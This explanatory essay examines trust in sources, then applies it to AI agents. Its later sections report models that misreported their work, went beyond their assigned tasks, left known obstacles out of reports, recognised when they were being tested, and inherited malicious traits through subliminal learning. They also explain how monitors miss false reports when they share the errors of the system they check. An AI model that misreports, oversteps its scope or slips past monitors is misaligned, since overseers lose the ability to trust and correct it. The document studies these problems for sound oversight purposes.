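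This last claim is too strong. If an authority is wrong more often than right on some subject, a reader who ignores it and keeps her old opinion may well do better than one who defers to it. Levy himself names the claims about Iraq's weapons as a possible case of powerful people creating a false appearance of expert agreement. His best defence is that Nora could not easily have recognised such a case beforehand, and that people who think they have recognised one are usually wrong.

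His argument also doesn't settle her choice between the *Times* and the website, since she would be relying on someone else's word either way. Shallow research would normally settle it, but that depends on mainstream sources being broadly reliable, which she has begun to doubt. Levy admits that shallow research can fail when those sources are bad, and gives the example of someone who learns about climate change from the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*.

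He suggests that Nora investigate like a pupil testing Hooke's law in a school laboratory. If the spring doesn't stretch as the law predicts, the pupil should suspect her own experiment long before she suspects the law. Likewise, if Nora's findings conflict with the experts', she should take that as a sign that she has made a mistake, though enough failures of different kinds can eventually count against the experts. This seems sensible for physics but less convincing for a defector's claims about a hospital basement, because few of the experts had been there either.

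Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, doubts that anyone has shown how urgent the problem is. Most people sometimes reject an expert on a particular fact, such as the path of the bullet that killed President Kennedy, and she knows of no studies showing that conspiracy theorists do so consistently. She agrees that it would be worrying if they rejected people who knew how to tell true conspiracy theories from false ones, but nobody has identified any such people.

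Most readers don't need them, though. A parent deciding about a vaccine needs advice from someone who knows about vaccines, and such people are fairly easy to find. Rejecting that advice can do harm, even if everybody else sometimes rejects experts too.

In one of Tsapos's computer simulations, a source tells three undecided people that a claim is true. The one who trusts the source at 0.9 comes to believe the claim, the one at 0.5 stays undecided, and the one at 0.2 comes to believe the opposite. As in Olsson's model, if Nora distrusts the *Times* enough, she will take its reports as evidence that the opposite is true. One credulous story about a defector can't justify that much distrust, because the paper would have to be wrong more often than right.

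### Where general distrust leads

Baurmann and Cohnitz (2021) explain in *Trust No One?* how one false belief can lead somebody to distrust nearly everyone. Most people can't check a scientist's competence. They trust scientists because they trust their parents, who trusted a teacher or a family doctor, who had reasons to trust the scientists. If a woman comes to believe, falsely, that drug companies have paid scientists and journalists to hide harm from vaccines, she can no longer rely on a university degree to decide whom to believe. Her friends seem less reliable too, since those scientists and journalists seem to have fooled them.

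She then relies more on people who share her suspicion, and they influence both what she believes and whom she trusts. When journalists investigate and find nothing, she can conclude that they are part of the conspiracy. Baurmann and Cohnitz call this unjustified if her only reason is that the journalists disagreed with her. But they also point out that it can be rational for someone who already distrusts institutions in general. She ends up trusting only a small group, whose members can easily mislead her.

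People are not always consistent in their distrust. Many who reject what doctors say about vaccines still go to a doctor with a broken leg. Baurmann and Cohnitz respond that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, even on unrelated subjects, which suggests that their distrust does spread. They also concede that narrow trust would be the right response in a country whose institutions really were corrupt, so their disagreement with defenders of conspiracy theorising is partly about how well our institutions work.

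### What people do when someone discredits a source

The most direct evidence Baurmann and Cohnitz cite that distrust spreads is a 2015 experiment by Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick. Participants read an article in which Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, suggested that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had manipulated unemployment figures for political reasons. Reading it affected how much they said they trusted the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the presidency, local police and even local schools.

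Baurmann and Cohnitz stress that Welch hadn't accused any of these other institutions. Some of the lost trust could still be reasonable, since the Census Bureau also produces government statistics and a president might benefit from better unemployment figures. It is much harder to see why the accusation should affect trust in local schools. The participants also had only an accusation, which should have moved them less than a proven fraud.

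The participants rated public institutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether one newspaper's loss of trust lowers or raises trust in its competitors. To find out, researchers could show people a proven error by one paper and tell some of them that the cause was careless checking and others that it was political bias. They could then measure trust in a similar paper and in an outlet with opposite politics. If people reason well, those told about careless checking should lose trust in outlets that check even less, and those told about bias should lose trust in outlets that share it. Researchers could also record what participants read afterwards, since people can say they distrust all news and still keep reading the same outlet.

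There is more evidence about correcting people who have believed a bad source. *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (Porter, 2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Swire and colleagues in which people, even his supporters, believed Donald Trump's false statements less after learning they were false. But Nyhan and Reifler found in 2010 that corrections often failed with ideological groups and could even strengthen the false belief.

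A 2020 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky may help explain the failures. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a source people found credible. Walter and Tukachinsky therefore recommend attacking the source's credibility instead of stressing the expertise of whoever makes the correction. Showing that a source is biased also explains why the falsehood appeared.

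Porter recommends the same approach, which he calls trust undercutting. In his example, Beth trusts Infowars and reads there that the Grammys lied about Taylor Swift breaking records. When the BBC reports that Swift did break them, Beth keeps her belief and trusts the BBC less. Porter suggests showing her that Alex Jones of Infowars doesn't care about his audience or lacks integrity, which may be easier than refuting Jones's whole worldview.

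The meta-analysis supports this advice only indirectly. People who keep believing claims from a credible source may also keep trusting the source, and Beth could dismiss an attack on Jones for the same reason she dismissed the BBC. If the attack succeeded, it would remove her reason for believing that the Grammys lied, but it wouldn't show that Swift broke the records. It should also make the BBC more credible to Beth, because she would no longer hold its disagreement with Infowars against it.

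### How trust in a favoured source confirms itself

Beth's case also shows how trust in a source can grow without anyone checking it. Suppose a reader thinks a website and a newspaper each have a 60% chance of being reliable. As in the Bovens–Hartmann model, an unreliable source guesses. The reader thinks a certain claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that a guesser would assert it half the time. The website then makes the claim on three different days.

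Each time she sees the claim, she adjusts her trust in the website based on how likely the claim already seemed, forgetting, as people often do, that the website made it seem likely. She also treats every repetition as new evidence. The last column of the table gives her trust in the newspaper if she first hears it deny the claim at that point.

| Times the website has made the claim | Belief in the claim | Trust in the website | Trust in the newspaper after it denies the claim |
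|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

If the website would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, the second and third reports give her no new evidence. Her belief should stay at 0.80 and her trust in the website at 0.60. When the newspaper denies the claim, her trust in it should still fall, but only to 0.38. Instead she has almost stopped trusting the newspaper, which might have been the only source that could have corrected her.

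Looking for confirmation elsewhere may not help. Porter describes how Jones encourages his audience to look things up, and how some of what they find is on sites that he or his associates run. Other people's agreement can be just as uninformative. In another of Tsapos's simulations, everyone could talk freely, but their own research was no better than a coin toss. They soon split into two opposing camps, and on average their beliefs were no closer to the truth.

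A reader can escape the source's influence if she can check some of its claims herself, or if she trusts someone for reasons unrelated to it. Baurmann and Cohnitz therefore expect a family doctor to do more to change an anti-vaccine patient's mind than an announcement from the World Health Organization. They also advise families to keep inviting an uncle to Christmas dinner, whatever he now believes about the refugee crisis, because his relatives may be the only people outside his new circle he still trusts.

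## A withheld AI model and its less capable sibling

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had shelved an AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the results of internal safety tests. The next day it released a less capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Both can work as agents, meaning that a user gives them a goal, such as repairing a program, and they take many steps on their own before reporting what they did. Most users don't check every step, so they depend on the report much as the traveller depended on the clerk. Astra failed the tests partly because of its reports. A user who applies the principle and would have trusted Astra more than Sol must now trust Sol's reports less too.

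### What went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

The published details come mainly from what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her explanation that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further instructions.

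The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but it does not name the evaluations, so readers can't tell from it how often Astra misdescribed its work. OpenAI later confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November that cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

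An AI agent can go beyond its task without misreporting what it did. If it uses a website without permission and then says so, it has exceeded its scope, but its report is still true. Only misreporting bears directly on whether to believe what a model reports.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had meanwhile become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. So the tests discredited the larger model's honesty but also showed that it could do more.

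### How OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents the new model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that comes close to GPT-6 Astra for a fifth of the price. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and it is a different model from the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's safety figures, in which "Astra" evidently also means the released model.

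| Test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a computer-use safety stress test | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The new Sol did much better than the old one and slightly worse than the released Astra. These figures don't compare the new Sol with the withheld model. They also mostly measure Sol's actions, and a model that respects every warning could still exaggerate its results.

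Another of OpenAI's tests is more relevant to honesty. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes the company's claim that GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than GPT-6 Sol on "transparency about broken search tools". This test presumably checks whether a model admits that its search failed or answers as if it had found something, which would directly test whether it reports its own work truthfully, though only in one kind of situation. OpenAI also saw no attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol to bypass an automated safety reviewer, but it had seen none by GPT-6 Sol either, so this result doesn't show an improvement.

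### Ranking models by capability and by honesty

A model's report on its work is right, roughly speaking, when the model can tell what happened and reports it honestly. If competence and honesty are independent and a dishonest report is always wrong, the chance that a report is right is the model's competence multiplied by its honesty. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Competence | Honesty | Chance that its report is right |
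|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, before the finding | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Smaller model, before the finding | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Larger model, after the finding | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Smaller model, if its honesty comes from the same training | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Smaller model, if it does not | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The larger model ranked first only because it was more competent. The finding lowers the user's estimate of its honesty but not of its competence, so the original ranking gives no reason to think the smaller model is less honest than the user believed. If the two models' honesty has separate origins, the smaller model is now the better source.

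A user often won't know which of the last two rows applies. If she thinks there is a probability q that the two models owe their honesty to the same training, her estimate for the smaller model is:

0.72(1 − q) + 0.48q = 0.72 − 0.24q

This is higher than the larger model's 0.57 as long as q is below 0.625. So even if she thinks the models are slightly more likely than not to share the fault, she should trust the smaller one less than before but still more than the larger one.

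When one model is more capable than another, some doubts about the first also apply to the second. If the larger model can do everything the smaller one can, but can't read a certain type of file, then the smaller one can't read it either. As with the two lookouts in the tower, this ranking is fixed but doesn't cover honesty.

### Whether larger models are more honest

If honesty reliably rose with capability, a large model's dishonesty would be a reason to worry about a smaller one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. Earlier tests of "truthfulness" often checked only whether a model's answers were correct, so a model that knew more looked more honest.

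MASK separates accuracy from honesty by questioning a model about the same fact in different ways. Neutral questions establish what the model believes, if it has a consistent belief. Another prompt pressures it to say something else, for example by casting it as a press officer for a company with something to hide. The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. A model that states its own mistaken belief is therefore inaccurate but honest.

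Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Those trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, and many lied readily under pressure, including some that did well on older truthfulness tests. This is good evidence against assuming that larger models are more honest, but weaker evidence about the effect of size itself, because different companies trained the models in different ways.

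It is also unclear how well lying in MASK predicts false reports of finished work. A model might often play a dishonest press officer, which is roughly what it was instructed to do, but almost never deceive the person instructing it by claiming to have run tests it never ran.

OpenAI's results from later in 2026 don't show a consistent relationship either. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released in September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model. The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but worse at reporting its work. In the table of safety figures, the more expensive Astra did slightly better than the new Sol.

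These results measure different things, and flags for misbehaviour don't measure honesty. The fall in flags could also be partly misleading, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But if honesty can fall from one version to the next while capability rises, how a company trains a particular version probably matters more than the model's size.

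### How two models could come to share a fault

A family name doesn't establish what OpenAI's models have in common. Sol could share a fault with Astra if both started from the same base model, if both were trained with the same rewards, or if one was trained on the other's outputs.

A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Later training shapes how it behaves. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI also planned to look for the cause of the problems and correct them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. So OpenAI apparently thought the base model was sound, or at least that later training could repair it.

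If the fault came from rewards, its relevance to Sol depends on whether Sol was trained with the same ones. Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever a grading program accepts its work, and the program can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished. Agents of any size could learn to exaggerate. The grading program would have the same role as the economists' school. If engineers had instead introduced the fault in a training step meant to make Astra more persistent, and had skipped that step for Sol, Astra's failure would be very weak evidence about Sol.

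One model may also have learned from the other, since companies often train a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that removing every bad example from those outputs doesn't always prevent the cheaper model from picking up the other's bad behavior.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions,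 compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests that the lists contained no message about owls that any reader could have found. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why the base model matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the network's output for a given input changes with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd.

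If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on:

dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's love of owls. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ and the argument no longer works.

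This makes subliminal learning less likely to pass traits from a large model to a small one. Networks of different sizes can't start from identical weights, although a company could make a small network by cutting down a large one. If Sol is a smaller network than Astra, as its price suggests, subliminal learning would probably require Sol to have been cut down from Astra or made in some similar way.

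Ordinary imitation doesn't require the two models to share a base. If a large model's reports regularly leave out failed steps, a small model trained on those reports will learn to leave them out too. The bad examples are visible in the data, and someone can find and remove them by checking the reports against what the large model did.

### Two later models with a similar fault

Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released another pair of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

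An agent omits a known obstacle if, for example, it reports that it has summarised a client's accounts without mentioning that two files wouldn't open. Every sentence of its report may be true, but the user will still believe something false. The fault resembles the one Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The GPT-6.2 results are better evidence that sibling models can share a reporting fault than anything known about the GPT-6.1 pair. A user who knew only about GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions, and therefore suspected GPT-6.2 Sol, would have been right. But the results don't show that the smaller model inherited the fault from the larger one, since changes in how OpenAI trained both could have caused it. They also don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol had the fault. Two models released together share a generation, and probably more of their training than models released months apart, but OpenAI withheld one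 of the 6.1 models and released the other.

thezvi is less reassured than OpenAI by the scores that stayed the same. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he regards an unchanged score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That is plausible for tests that a model can recognise as tests. It can't explain why the models got worse at mentioning obstacles, unless they had also become worse at recognising that particular test.

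### When a model vouches for itself

Most people would think it pointless for a user who doubts Sol to ask it whether its last report was honest. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2014), the philosopher David James Barnett examines why it seems illegitimate to use a source's own testimony to establish its reliability.

He distinguishes two ways of doing it. In self-verification, the hearer asks the source whether it is reliable and accepts the answer. In bootstrapping, she builds a track record for the source from its own reports. For example, a user might ask Sol twenty questions about a program and accept each answer. She then counts all twenty as correct and concludes that Sol is extremely reliable, although she has never compared any of the answers with the program.

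Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that a source's word counts no less about its own reliability than about other subjects. A hearer shouldn't rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On this view, a user with no independent reason to trust Sol has no more reason to believe "I ran the tests" than "my reports are honest". If she does have an independent reason, she may use Sol's reports about itself as evidence.

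The Bovens–Hartmann model gives a similar answer. Suppose the user thinks that Sol is reliable with probability 0.6. A reliable source will say that it is reliable, and an unreliable one will say so with probability a. After Sol vouches for itself, her trust should be:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4a)

If an unreliable model would claim to be reliable 95% of the time, her trust rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. If it would make the claim half the time, her trust rises to 0.75. A source's claim to be reliable is therefore evidence only to the extent that an unreliable source would be less likely to make it. She can't find out how often unreliable sources would make that claim by asking Sol.

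*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI tried to train a version of GPT-5 to admit when it had done something wrong. The model first answers the user as usual, then writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated to get a better score loses no reward by admitting it.

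On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average rate of false negatives, where the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess, was 4.4%. The model may have failed to confess to a larger share of its misbehaviour than this, because the rate also depends on how often it broke its instructions. If 4.4% is a share of all the answers, and the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. The researchers attributed most of the missed confessions to confusion, such as misreading ambiguous instructions, rather than deliberate concealment, so a model can fail to confess through lack of competence as well as dishonesty.

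A confession of misbehaviour and a clean report also differ in how much they should move the user. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks, confesses to 80% of its misbehaviour, and wrongly confesses in 5% of the tasks that it did properly. After a clean report, the chance that it misbehaved is:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 = 2.3%

After a confession, the chance is 64%. If the model confessed to only 30% of its misbehaviour, a clean report would reduce the chance only from 10% to 7.6%. Whether a clean report from Sol is reassuring therefore depends on how often Sol fails to confess misbehaviour. The rate for a version of GPT-5 is no substitute, because findings about one model, good or bad, don't automatically apply to another.

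Whatever leads a model to cheat may also lead it to hide the cheating, just as a bank clerk can be truthful about opening hours but lie about money missing from his own till. This is a reason not to assume that a source's record on other subjects applies to questions about itself. Somebody might object to Barnett that it makes self-reports special, but it is compatible with Barnett's view. The confessions research avoids the problem by measuring self-reports directly, on tasks where the researchers can establish what the model did. Having a second model judge the first also avoids relying on a model to vouch for itself, though the user then depends on the judge.

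### Testing the smaller model directly

The best way to find out whether Sol shares Astra's fault is to give Sol tasks with known outcomes and compare its reports with what happened. Fairly few tests can outweigh everything a user could infer from the two models' relationship.

Suppose she thinks that Sol's training has left it honest in either 90% or 60% of its reports. At first she gives the worse possibility a probability of 10%, so she expects 87% of its reports to be honest. After hearing about Astra she raises that probability to 50%, and her estimate of Sol's honesty falls to 75%. Testers then give Sol ten tasks that it is able to report on correctly, and nine of its reports are honest. The result is more likely if Sol is the better kind of model by a factor of:

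(0.9 / 0.6)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.4) = 9.6

The probability that Sol is the worse kind drops from 50% to 9%, and her estimate of its honesty returns to 87%, so the ten tests have cancelled the effect of the news about Astra. If only six of the ten reports had been honest, that probability would have risen to 96%, and she would have had a much stronger reason to distrust Sol than its connection with Astra could give her.

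The calculation assumes that Sol behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a badly trained Sol recognised half the tests and was as honest in those as a well-trained one. It would give honest reports in 75% of tests, and nine honest reports out of ten would lower the probability of bad training only from 50% to 33%. If it recognised every test, she could learn nothing from the results about how it was trained.

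This is a realistic concern about OpenAI's models. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation of its results. According to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Such awareness is a reason to make tests more like real work, as OpenAI tried to do by simulating internal coding tasks.

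It also matters that OpenAI both sells Sol and tested it. Its decision to withhold Astra counts slightly in Sol's favour. If the company released every model regardless of the results, users would have no reason to take its tests seriously, but it gave up a planned October launch of Astra, the more capable model. How much this supports Sol depends on whether OpenAI tested both models for the same defects, and the *Journal* doesn't name the tests that Astra failed.

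Users can do some of the checking themselves. They can disconnect a search tool, ask Sol a question that requires it, and see whether the answer mentions the failure. They can also compare a sample of a coding agent's reports with its command log, which will usually show whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.

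## AI systems and the AI monitors that check them

Few users have time to compare everything an AI agent reports with its command log, so companies have other AI models do much of the checking. A monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's outputs, reasoning or actions and reports whether anything looks wrong. Anyone who relies on a monitor has two sources, the monitor and the system it checks. If they learn that the system is less reliable than they thought, they have to decide how much they can still trust the monitor's approval.

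Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, already uses monitors to check AI agents on a large scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions that month. Another reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

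The rate of blocked actions would be low if the agents rarely did anything wrong, but also if the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

### How a monitor can depend on the system

Suppose an agent repairs a program and reports that all the tests pass, but the testing tool stopped before running any of them and printed no error message. The monitor might accept the report because it relied on the same evidence as the agent, conferred with the agent, or shares a background with it.

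If the monitor reads only the agent's report, the monitor and the agent share evidence. The report doesn't mention that the tool stopped, so even an excellent monitor would pass it. The company can fix this by giving the monitor something the agent didn't write, such as the tool's own log. Anthropic did something similar in a study of how people use its coding agent. A model read each session's transcript and labelled the kind of work, and Anthropic compared the labels with data its software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. That figure doesn't measure how many sessions changed code but got a different label.

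Conferring happens when the monitor sees the agent's explanation as well as the log, for example that the tests must have passed because the tool printed no errors. Explanations often help, and a monitor that never sees them will probably raise more false alarms. But a plausible explanation can also lead the monitor to accept work it would otherwise have questioned. A company could have the monitor judge the log first, then show it the explanation and record whether its verdict changed.

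Some monitors also read the system's chain of thought, which is useful only if it shows what the system is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

If the two models share a background, the monitor can read the whole log, ignore the explanation and still pass the false report. Both may have learned in training that a tool has succeeded if it prints no errors. Their shared training then plays the same role as the economists' school, and giving the monitor more to read doesn't help.

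### What a pass is worth after the system is discredited

Suppose a monitor passes 95% of true reports and 20% of false ones, and 10% of the system's reports are false. Out of 1,000 reports, it passes 855 of the 900 true ones and 20 of the 100 false ones. Of the 875 reports it passes, 2.3% are false.

An investigation then finds that 30% of the system's reports are false. If the monitor's errors are independent of the system's, it still catches four in five false reports. Out of 1,000 reports, it passes 665 true ones and 60 false ones, so 8.3% of the passed reports are false. The monitor's error rates haven't changed, but a passed report is more likely to be false than before because there are more false reports for the monitor to miss.

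Now suppose that half of the 300 false reports rest on an error that the monitor also makes, and that it always passes those. It then passes all 150 of them and 30 of the other 150, so 180 of the 845 reports it passes are false, or 21%. In this case the finding discredits the monitor as well as the system, because the monitor passes 60% of the false reports. The original figure of 20% may have been accurate for the false reports that the monitor's developers tested it on, if none of those rested on the shared error.

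A weaker monitor that passes 40% of false reports, but shares no errors with the system, would pass 120 of the 300. If it also passes 95% of true reports, 15% of the reports it passes are false. The less accurate monitor is therefore the better check. More generally, if a share s of the false reports rest on the shared error, the first monitor passes this proportion of them:

s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.8s

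This is more than 40% whenever s is above a quarter.

The last column of the table gives the share of flagged reports, the ones a monitor doesn't pass, that really are false.

| Situation | False reports among those passed | False reports among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 2.3% | 64% |
| After it, separate errors | 8.3% | 87% |
| After it, half the false reports rest on a shared error | 21% | 77% |
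| After it, weaker monitor with separate errors | 15% | 84% |

Discrediting an AI system makes its monitor's flags more credible, even when the monitor shares half of the system's errors. A flag contradicts the system, so it gains credibility in the same way as the second ferry witness's account when he had disagreed with the first witness. A company that discovers a blind spot in its monitor should worry about the reports the monitor passed, but it has no reason to ignore the monitor's flags.

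### How often different models make the same mistakes

The worked example assumed that half of the false reports rest on a shared error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar real models' errors are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often their answers matched.

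| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an underlying architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

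A monitor from another company can have nearly the same faults as the system it checks. On the HELM benchmark, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Random guessing is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key might also inflate the results. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most, since they make fewer real errors, so it could partly explain why more accurate models share more of their errors.

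Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how much two models agree with how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Models usually give each possible answer a probability. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the two models give to an option, m₁ and m₂ for the average probability each gives to the correct option, and n for the number of options. Then:

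Observed agreement = the average over all questions of the sum of p₁ × p₂ over the options

Chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1 / (n − 1)

For example, suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one answer. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

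Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to other developers' models in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Leaving out pairs from the same developer reduced the risk that this trend merely reflected companies training one of their models on another. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may mean that companies' later training is making their models more alike.

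If this trend continues, a more capable replacement monitor would catch more of the errors it doesn't share with the system, but it might also share more of the system's errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) reports more encouraging results for newer models. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether agents' work met written requirements, and their mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding tasks and treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the Gemini and Claude models sometimes overlooked missing steps.

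This doesn't show that their errors are independent. If two verifiers each got 30% of items wrong, independently of each other, both would be wrong on about 18% of the items that at least one got wrong. An overlap of 16% or 21% could therefore be close to chance or well above it, depending on how many mistakes each model made. The results do suggest that a company should consider what kind of mistakes a monitor makes as well as who built it, since Gemini and Claude come from different companies but were both too lenient in coding.

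*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared general language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two kinds of judge shared errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev, even after the researchers warned them that Jev reads instructions too literally. Using the vendors' higher-tier models didn't remove the correlation. The researchers couldn't separate several possible causes, including similar training, a reluctance to give top marks, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. If the last explanation is right, some of the shared errors come from instructions that left out those conventions.

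### Judges that favour similar models

An AI judge without an answer key usually has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Shared errors are enough to produce this pattern, though it can look like favoritism toward similar models.

Kim and colleagues used accurate models as judges, treating each one's answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A company that uses a small model to monitor a larger one should therefore expect some false alarms about good work.

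Goel and colleagues tested for the same tendency in judges that mark written answers. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges marked the free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

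Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the mark it received was 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models both resemble good judges and deserve higher marks. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They can't yet show that similarity causes the higher marks, since that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

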